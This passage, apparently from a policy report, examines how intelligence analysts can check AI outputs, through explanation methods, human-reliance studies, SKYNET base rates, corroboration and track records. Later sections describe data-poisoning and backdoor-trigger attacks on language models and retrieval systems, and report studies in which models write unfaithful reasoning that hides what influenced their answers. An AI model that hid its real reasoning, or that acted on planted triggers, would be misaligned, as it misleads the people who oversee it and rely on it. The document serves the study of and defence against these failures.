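In a later paper, "Overcoming Algorithm Aversion" (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only very slightly, and that their forecasts improved as a result. Adjustment works well for a number such as an exam score, but it is harder to see what a small adjustment would be when a machine classifies a ship as carrying nuclear components and the choice is whether to board it.

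### How far the findings apply to senior officials

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of ordinary people by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that officials have not had time to develop expertise in working with AI. This is reasonable for their task, although a soldier whose accuracy was barely better than chance would not keep the job for long. It is less convincing for ministers and generals, who read assessments, question their staff and choose between policies, and seldom classify anything themselves.

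Researchers have often found less deference among professionals than among the public. The cadets followed wrong advice less often, the American national security professionals gave algorithms less weight, and the Dutch civil servants did not follow advice selectively. But these results may not generalise, since Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in 1998 that professional pilots also made automation errors in a simulator. Studies of lay people probably overstate how easily a machine can change an expert's mind about her own subject, but they may be a fair guide to how she behaves outside it.

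In nearly all of these experiments, people also knew they were dealing with a machine. The officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship learned this only at the last moment, so any distrust of AI they had could not protect them before then.

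## Can an explanation show whether an output is right?

The senior British officials in the Turing Institute's exercise were uneasy about models that nobody could interpret. Suppliers often respond by attaching an explanation to each output. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation may have nothing to do with what produced the output, but it is plausible and can be as well written as a faithful one, so a reader usually cannot tell them apart from the text alone.

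A faithful explanation can also accompany a false output. Suppose a network labels a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher, and a faithful explanation attributes the label to eight wheels and a long canister. The explanation would be the same for an inflatable decoy with that outline. If it instead attributed the label to the snow around the vehicle, because most launchers in the training images stood in snow, the analyst would have good reason to disregard the label, though the vehicle might still be a launcher. Explanations are therefore better at exposing bad reasons for an output than at confirming that the output is right, and their ability to expose bad reasons depends on the method used to produce them.

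### Scores for how much each input mattered

A program might rate the threat from a missile brigade on a scale from 0 to 100, starting at 10 and adding points for three factors.

| Factor | Points if present |
|---|---|
| Fuel deliveries to the base have risen | 40 |
| Commanders have cancelled leave | 20 |
| Radio traffic has fallen | 10 |

The rating is 80 when all three inputs are present. A simple way to score an input is to remove it and see how far the rating falls. Removing the fuel deliveries lowers the rating from 80 to 40, so fuel scores 40. The same method gives 20 for leave and 10 for radio traffic. These scores and the starting 10 add up to 80, so they explain the output completely and faithfully.

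The figures in the explanation would be the same if the brigade were preparing for a routine exercise, if the fuel report were false, or if the designer had no good reason to give fuel 40 points. They describe the program's arithmetic and contain no evidence about what the adversary intends. But they help an analyst decide what to check. Half of the rating depends on the fuel report, so if that came from a single informant of doubtful reliability, she should check the report first.

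Neural networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways. Suppose the program adds 60 points only when fuel deliveries have risen and commanders have also cancelled leave, plus 10 for radio traffic. The rating is again 80. Removing either fuel or leave lowers the rating by 60, so the three scores total 130, although the program added only 70 points. Shapley values, which the popular tool SHAP estimates, avoid this double counting by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Fuel and leave get 30 each and radio traffic gets 10, which adds up to the correct 70. But a reader would naturally assume that cancelled leave adds 30 points by itself, when it adds nothing unless fuel deliveries have also risen.

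Another common tool, LIME, hides parts of the input at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a simple model that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. If the simple model agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent.

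An explanation can closely match a model's outputs without showing how the model produced them. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race could roughly reproduce the scores of one that does not.

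For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most affected the output. Such a map would show that a network relied on snow. But Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A supplier who shows only the map for the correct label hides this weakness. If a map highlights the vehicle in a satellite image, the analyst learns which pixels mattered but not why they suggested a launcher.

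### Source citations

Many chatbots search a collection of documents, then write an answer from the results with a citation after each sentence. Citations have a large advantage over input scores because a reader can open the document and see whether it supports the sentence, without knowing anything about the network.

A citation can be correct without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the generated answer depended on the cited document. A model may instead answer from what it learned in training and attach a document that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

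Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this with a small language model. They gave it five passages and asked who plays the Joker in a Batman film. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into another of the passages, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

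Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the planted words moved the citation in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims. On a fourth set, based on web pages, they moved it in 2.9 per cent. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct answers. These versions' citations were not detectably more faithful, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more.

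Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one citation in seven as unfaithful. But their test measures how often planted words can move a citation, and most documents do not contain words copied from the answer. The rate of misleading citations in ordinary use could be lower or higher. The models tested were also much smaller than those governments buy. The test still showed that similar wording can be enough to attract a citation, which should worry a service whose adversaries plant documents.

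If an analyst only wants to know whether a claim is true, a correct but unfaithful citation still leads her to real support. But if she cited that document under ODNI's Directive 206, the record of provenance would be wrong, because the document played no part in producing the claim. A reader who later learned that the document was forged would withdraw the claim for the wrong reason. Citations also cannot show whether a source is trustworthy, since a forged cargo manifest would still support a sentence about the cargo.

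### A language model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model computes each new word partly from the words it has already written, so these steps can affect the answer, but they may not include everything that affected it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers can rarely inspect a model's internal mechanisms directly, so they look for inconsistencies in its behaviour, such as when a model changes its answer because of a hint and then justifies the new answer on other grounds.

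In a typical experiment, a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding a hint such as a remark that a professor favours C, and the model answers C. The hint very probably caused the change, so they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation does not show that it is complete.

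Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1 again, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of training predicted this rate better than the size of the model. The low figures from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to reasoning models in general, though an agency would have to test the model it uses.

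These percentages are less precise than they look, because somebody has to decide whether a vague sentence counts as mentioning the hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an official who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

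The experiments also test only influences that researchers planted. A model could mention all of these and still omit others that nobody thought to look for. In intelligence work, the most common hint may be the analyst's own opinion, which may affect a chatbot's conclusion much as the professor's remark did. The models in Young's experiments mentioned hints of this kind only 53.9 per cent of the time.

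Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning by altering it. For example, if a model writes that fuel deliveries have tripled and concludes that a deployment is likely, an engineer can change "tripled" to "halved" and let the model continue from there. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats the written steps as weak evidence about the underlying computation if the conclusion stays the same across many such changes. The result is not conclusive, because the model may have corrected the altered step without writing down the correction. In an earlier study of this type, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of the written steps varied substantially from task to task, so a good result on mathematics puzzles would not carry over to intelligence summaries.

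Reasoning can also look responsible while the output departs from the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that had to report the content of sources faithfully, including sources that conflicted with their training. In 65.1 per cent of its reasoning on such sources, a Claude model gave reasons for treating the source as misinformation and then produced an unfaithful report. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it in the reasoning, while 81.3 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful. An analyst who wants to know what a hostile broadcaster claimed needs the original claim, even if it is false. If she sees only the model's reasoning and not the original instruction, she may mistake the unfaithful report for good judgement.

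Written reasoning can still help people catch problems. Bowen Baker and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, argue that it can be very informative for monitoring even when it does not exactly match the internal computation. Monitoring it may become harder, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

An analyst can also check the reasoning as an argument. If one step quotes a cable, she can look up the cable. If another infers uranium enrichment from a shipment of vacuum pumps, an engineer can judge whether that follows. This check works whether or not the steps produced the answer, but it requires access to the evidence and someone who understands the subject.

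### Reading a network's internal activity

Researchers with access to a network's weights can study the numbers it computes internally instead of the text it produces. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict a property, such as sarcasm, from those numbers. To build a probe for sarcasm, researchers would collect sentences that people had marked as sarcastic or sincere, record the network's internal numbers for each, and train the probe to distinguish the two groups. If it succeeds on new sentences, the numbers contain information about sarcasm. However, the network may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something that only accompanies sarcasm, such as exclamation marks.

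A probe finds only the properties that researchers thought to look for. Other methods split the activity into many components, called features, without researchers deciding in advance what each one represents. Typically a second network learns to rebuild each pattern of activity from a small number of features, chosen from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature, for example "bridges" or "legal language". The names are people's interpretations, and the rebuilt activity never matches the original perfectly.

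In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate sum, another determined its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. This explanation was unfaithful to the process that had produced the correct answer. The researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

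*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how a small change in activity at a given layer of the network would affect the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. This effect is averaged over a thousand sample texts. Researchers can then take the layer's activity at any moment and list the words it most disposes the model to produce.

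The lens can reveal calculations that never appear in the text. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. In another experiment, the model was asked to think of a sport, and the lens listed "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the model's activity with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the component changed the answer.

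The lens can put only a small part of the network's activity into words. That part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activity (how much it differs from case to case), and the median for individual concepts was 6 to 7 per cent. The rest is not all a mystery, because some of it handles routine matters such as grammar, and other tools can read parts of it. Though small, the readable part affected the model's answers more than the rest did. When the researchers swapped only the readable part of a concept, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

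A network can still use information that the lens does not display. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for an adjective and asked for the next word. The model supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens's lists until they asked which part of speech came next. So an auditor who searched for "decoy" and found nothing could not conclude that the possibility of a decoy had not affected the output. The lens also works best for concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single unit, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly uninterpretable.

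Researchers have begun using the lens to test written reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes VERITAS, a program that compares the words in the lens with the steps a model writes down. It detected unfaithful reasoning better than the alternatives on two sets of test cases and two models, but its developers caution that its output is a diagnostic aid and not ground truth about how the model behaves.

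An agency that rents a commercial chatbot usually cannot use any of these tools, because the supplier keeps the model's weights private. Even if it could, finding "launcher" in the network's activity would show only that the concept contributed to the output. Internal methods might give a valuable warning that a model's answer conflicts with information elsewhere in its activity, but they would not detect an error that the network had learned from bad data and reproduced consistently.

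### What explanations do to the people who read them

Explanations might still be useful if they helped people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave recommendations and stated its confidence. Some participants also saw explanations, which for the reviews highlighted the most influential words.

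People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. On the beer reviews, average accuracy was 89 per cent when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88 per cent when they also saw its main reasons. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The exception was the book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were obvious to most people.

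Language models produce much more fluent explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an imaginary chatbot. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that few people inspect the evidence behind such links.

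*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closest to testing people in the position of a decision-maker who cannot check an output. Participants with a high school education saw answers to very hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw different supporting material.

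| Material shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. Seeing the full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and barely changed how many wrong ones they accepted, which is an improvement. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than 4 percentage points.

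People who saw arguments on both sides rejected wrong answers more often than people who saw no explanation, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues had much larger groups and found no significant benefit from explaining the two most likely answers instead of one. Presenting both sides requires few resources and fits the existing rule that analysts must assess alternatives, but there is little evidence yet that it makes decisions more accurate.

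Participants were also poor judges of whether an explanation was faithful. They rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. They found the full reasoning, which came from the model that had produced the answers, the least helpful. A supplier who chose explanations by customer satisfaction would probably choose the less faithful ones.

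*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of explanations. It again used the law school logic questions, with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw explanations by a language model scored 72.5 per cent, better than the AI alone. The group with explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5 per cent in the other group. However, they still left more than half of the errors uncorrected, and each group had only 20 people.

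On visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

The difference between the two tasks makes sense, because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, whereas a verbal description of a visual pattern is hard to compare with the picture. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued in "In Search of Verifiability" (2024) that explanations seldom improve decisions unless they help people verify the answer. An analyst can likewise check an explanation that directs her to a readable cable. But if the only evidence is a pattern that a network learned from deleted sonar recordings,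 an explanation may raise her confidence without giving her anything to check.

### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin proposes that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a simple points system, instead of trying to explain black boxes. Such a model is its own explanation, and the explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. She argues that this need not reduce accuracy, contrary to a common view. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as ages or numbers of arrests, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

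Her main example is again COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending equally well. Using more factors also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If clerks make an error in 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three factors, the figure is 3 per cent.

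Readable models also make it easier for people to add information that the models lack. COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. They could see the omission at once if the model were a list of three rules. An analyst who knew that a threat rating left out the weather could adjust for a flooded road. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results led her team to correct faulty data, which improved the predictions much more.

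The usual reply to Rudin is that her evidence concerns data in tables, whereas intelligence agencies most want help with language and images. A single pixel or word means little alone, and nobody has built readable rules that can translate intercepted speech or summarise a thousand articles as well as a large neural network. An agency that insisted on readable models for these tasks might have to leave most of its material unexamined. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but argues that developers can still make parts of such models interpretable. One such model classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of known examples. The user can see which examples the model chose, but a neural network still computes how similar they are.

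Agencies could often divide the work between an opaque network and a points system that people can read. The network might count the vehicles outside a missile base, and the points system could combine that count with fuel deliveries and cancelled leave. An analyst could check the count against the image and dispute how many points each factor gets. This would not work for a summary of a thousand articles, because the network selects the facts as well as putting them into words.

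A readable model can also be wrong. Even if a Politburo member had followed every step of VRYAN's arithmetic, it would not have shown him whether the United States intended to attack.

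## How can an output be checked when its reasoning cannot be read?

An analyst who cannot follow a machine's reasoning can still test its output, just as a doctor can learn how often a blood test is wrong without understanding its chemistry. She can trace the output to the records behind it, look for other evidence, compare it with a second system's output, count the system's past mistakes, or give the system cases whose answers she knows. But each check requires something an intelligence service may lack, and an adversary can interfere with most of them.

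### Tracing an output back to its sources

Tracing means following a claim back to a raw record, such as the recording of an intercepted call, and examining that record. According to a commentary in The Cipher Brief, to do this an agency must know where each piece of data came from, how it moved and changed, who validated it, who can modify it, and whether the system logs the modifications. A claim can't be traced past a step that drops the record's identifier. Officials reportedly discovered the error about the Chinese ship by tracing the claim to the original data.

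Tracing can't help when the information exists only in a network's weights, because there is no record to open. Secrecy rules can also block tracing. The Cipher Brief warns that an AI tool may draw on sources its user is not allowed to see and reveal their contents in a summary. An analyst using such a tool can also be left with a claim whose source she cannot open, so she has to find a colleague who can.

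Even a successful trace shows only what the record contains, and the record may be wrong or forged. Tracing can also show that two reports have the same origin, as when KGB officers in London sent Moscow stories they had found in British newspapers.

### SKYNET and the base-rate problem

A single source is weakest when the machine is looking for something rare. The best-documented example in intelligence is SKYNET, a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested in 2012 to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides, which Edward Snowden leaked.

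The NSA believed that a handful of phones belonged to couriers, and it wanted to find others used in similar ways. The program examined 80 features of each phone's behaviour, such as how often it travelled. It used a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts phones through a series of yes-or-no questions. The program scored about 55 million "selectors", which are identifiers such as phone numbers. One person can have several phones, so the number of people may differ.

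To test the program, the NSA used seven known courier phones and 100,000 random ones, which it assumed did not belong to couriers. It withheld each courier phone in turn, trained the program on the other six, and checked whether the program could find the withheld phone. With the threshold set so that the program missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones.

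Even with a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent, most flagged phones would belong to people who are not couriers if couriers are rare. Suppose that 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. The program would find 50 of them, but it would also flag about 99,000 other phones, a figure that Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also published. The chance that a flagged phone belonged to a courier would be about 0.05 per cent. The slides do not include an estimate of the number of couriers, but even with 1,000 the chance would be only 0.5 per cent.

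The base-rate problem arises when the target is rare, because a small error rate among a huge number of innocent people produces far more false alarms than correct identifications. An official who hears only that the false alarm rate is 0.18 per cent may wrongly conclude that a flagged person is 99.8 per cent likely to be a courier.

The NSA later added training data from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent. That would still mean about 4,400 false alarms, and each flagged phone would have about a 1 per cent chance of being correctly flagged.

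In the NSA's defence, it did not have to assume that every flagged phone belonged to a courier. Its analysts checked the 500 phones that the improved program scored highest and found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of them. A random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The program was therefore much better than chance at finding phones that interested the NSA, but the agency could have been monitoring those phones for reasons unrelated to couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

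The test was also very small. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) quotes the statistician Patrick Ball, who objected that there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model. The program found four couriers out of seven, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. Ball also warned against testing a model on the records used to train it. The NSA avoided this for the couriers by withholding each one from training in turn, but the slides do not make clear whether it did the same for the random phones.

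The Hacker News' headline goes well beyond the slides, which contain no evidence that anyone died because of a SKYNET score. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says it is unlikely that officials used such a program alone to choose targets, and more likely that it was one of several sources. How much the other sources protected innocent people would depend on whether they contained the same errors.

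### How much a second source helps

Suppose a second source is as accurate as SKYNET, finding half of the couriers and wrongly flagging 0.18 per cent of everyone else, and its errors are independent of SKYNET's. Among the people SKYNET had flagged, it would also flag 25 of the 50 couriers but only about 178 of the 99,000 innocent people. A third such source would leave almost no innocent people on the list.

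| Sources that flag the person | Couriers | Innocent people | Chance of being a courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| Two | 25 | 178 | 12% |
| Three | 12.5 | 0.3 | 97% |

Each flag multiplies the odds that the person is a courier by about 278, which is the 50 per cent hit rate divided by the 0.18 per cent false alarm rate. Corroboration can therefore turn very weak evidence into strong evidence, but an agency that required three flags would miss 87 or 88 of the 100 couriers.

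The calculation assumes that the two sources make their errors independently. If the second source is another program that analyses the same phone records in the same way, it will flag the same 50 couriers and 99,000 innocent people, and the chance that a flagged person is a courier will stay at 0.05 per cent. If the second source repeats just one in ten of SKYNET's false alarms, about 9,900 innocent people will remain alongside 25 couriers, and the chance will be about 0.25 per cent instead of 12 per cent.

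Sources can share errors even if they use different data. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept (2015) reports that a slide listed him as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his job required him to travel and to call people who knew militants.

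The slide also included a watch-list number for Zaidan, so the government had apparently identified him as a suspect before SKYNET scored him. The watch-list entry and the score could both have resulted from his meetings with militants. An informant who saw the meetings could have mistaken him for a militant, and the same meetings would have made his phone records look suspicious. An official might then have mistaken the entry and the score for two independent sources that agreed. The slides do not include the reason he was on the list, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

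Evidence that Zaidan's job could not distort in the same way would be better corroboration. American forces seized files from bin Laden's compound when they killed him in 2011, and The Intercept reports that these files indicate al-Qaeda members saw Zaidan as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with. In one letter, bin Laden asked his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary.

### What a clean track record can prove

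Counting past mistakes requires knowing the correct answers and having enough cases. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 cases without an error support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate with 95 per cent confidence, as in the earlier example of the 300 discarded messages. In general, if n cases contain no errors, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3/n.

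| Cases checked without finding an error | Error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% |
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01% |

These numbers are less reassuring when applied to the SKYNET example. For a flagged phone to have an even chance of belonging to a courier, the program could wrongly flag only about 50 of the 55 million phones. To show that its error rate was that low, the NSA would have to test the program on about 3.3 million phones known to belong to innocent people and get no false alarms.

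Warnings of surprise attacks are even harder to check, because there have been so few attacks. A system that gave correct warnings of five past attacks could still miss up to 45 per cent of future ones. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers, so this figure comes from the full formula.) The five attacks would also be from different decades and involve different weapons. An agency can count false alarms more easily, since most days are peaceful. But 3,000 peaceful days without a false alarm only show that the rate is below one in 1,000 days, so there could still be a false alarm about every three years.

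People's decisions can also distort the record. If a government responds to a warning by reinforcing its border and the enemy then cancels the attack, the warning will look like a false alarm. If a navy searches only the ships that a program flags, it will discover the program's false alarms but not the smugglers the program missed. The navy could correct this by also searching some ships at random, though it would have to justify those searches to the ships' owners.

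### Scoring stated confidence

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. A calibrated system's claims are true as often as its probabilities imply, so about 80 of every 100 claims it rates at 80 per cent should be true.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a set of forecasts was from what happened. For example, a program might give the probability that each of five missile brigades will leave its base within a week. For each forecast, an analyst subtracts the probability from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The score is the average of the squares, and lower is better.

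| Forecast | Did the brigade leave? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 0.59, so the Brier score is about 0.12. A program that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. If the system had rounded each forecast to 0 or 1, it would have scored 0.20, because its one mistake would have had a squared error of 1. The Brier score therefore penalises overconfidence.

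For rare events, however, a useless system can have an excellent score. A program that gives a zero probability of attack every day for 10,000 days, during which one attack occurs, has a Brier score of 0.0001. An agency buying a warning system should ask for its score on the days before attacks as well as its average score.

Human confidence can also be informative without being well calibrated. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to read a debate, decide which of two statements was true, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. About 61 per cent of all judgements were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those rated 85 or higher. The most confident judgements were therefore overconfident if the ratings are read as probabilities, although the scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident,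 so the two are not exactly equivalent. If an agency finds a stable pattern like this in a machine's outputs, it can correct for it by treating claims rated 85 or higher as 75 per cent likely to be true.

### Planting cases with known answers

An agency that has few cases with known answers can create some. Airport security services do this when they project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of ordinary bags to see whether the screeners notice. An intelligence service could similarly add 100 invented messages about arms shipments to the material that a program sifts. If the program finds 90 of them, it probably finds most real messages of that kind.

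Planting messages is one of the few ways to measure what a system misses, because the agency knows how many planted messages there are. It also works while the system is in use, so it can detect a decline in performance after an update.

The result applies only if the planted messages resemble the real ones. If officers write their invented messages in plain language but real smugglers use code words, the program may pass the test and still miss real smugglers' messages. Realistic examples are especially hard to invent for something nobody has seen before, such as a new adversary's preparations for war. An agency must also remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them. In 1979, training data entered NORAD's live warning system and set off a false alarm.

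### Asking several models

Agencies can buy several language models and compare their answers. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on one question in a thousand. But if half of each model's mistakes come from something they share, such as the same false article in their training data, they will all be wrong together on about 5 per cent of questions, which is about fifty times as often as an analyst who assumed independence would expect. Adding more models with the same flaw would not bring the figure below 5 per cent.

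Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges that read a debate, discussed it with one another and then gave their final answers. In panels of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent during the discussion, a change that could be due to chance. In panels of seven that mixed models from different companies, it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

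When Carro and colleagues required panels of identical models to reach a consensus, the judges tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right, and accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. An agency would probably do better to collect each model's answer before any model sees the others'. The researchers had instructed the judges to hold particular beliefs, half of them false, so the experiment does not measure how often commercial models make the same mistakes in ordinary use.

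Disagreement between two models is easier to interpret than agreement. If they give opposite answers about a ship's cargo, at least one is wrong, and the analyst knows to check the manifest.

### Adversaries who plant evidence for the machine

All of these checks weaken when an adversary is trying to defeat them. In 1944 the Allies wanted Germany to expect an invasion at Calais instead of Normandy. They built dummy landing craft, broadcast the radio traffic of an army that did not exist, and had double agents send matching reports. German analysts had several kinds of evidence that agreed, but the same adversary controlled them all. The double agents had also built good track records by sending true information of little value.

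An adversary can plant false material in the data that a machine learns from or searches, which is called data poisoning. In "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. The number hardly changed with model size, though the largest model had trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. These models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and making a model produce a convincing falsehood may be harder than making it produce gibberish.

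Poisoning the documents that a chatbot searches may be easier, since an adversary does not need to influence the model's training. In "PoisonedRAG" (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts about a chosen question to a collection of millions, and the system gave the answer they wanted about 90 per cent of the time. They knew the questions in advance, but a foreign government could reasonably guess some of the questions that analysts ask about it.

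A poisoned system can have a clean track record. The 3/n rule assumes that future cases resemble a random sample of past ones, but an adversary can choose when a hidden trigger appears. If the system fails only when its input contains a rare phrase, 30,000 test cases without that phrase will not expose the problem. Comparing several models may not help if they learned from the same poisoned web pages, and tracing an output to its source may lead to a forged document that looks genuine.

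The Cipher Brief recommends testing systems with poisoned documents before deployment and monitoring them afterwards, though it cites no evidence on how well this works. Agencies can also limit who may add documents to a collection. The most useful protection is probably a source the adversary does not know about or cannot reach, such as a human agent. The analyst can ask what the adversary would most like her to believe, though too much suspicion would lead her to dismiss true warnings.

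### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In the hardest case, a system contains accurate information that would change a decision, but its users cannot check whether it reports that information truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery, and people watch the diamond through a camera.

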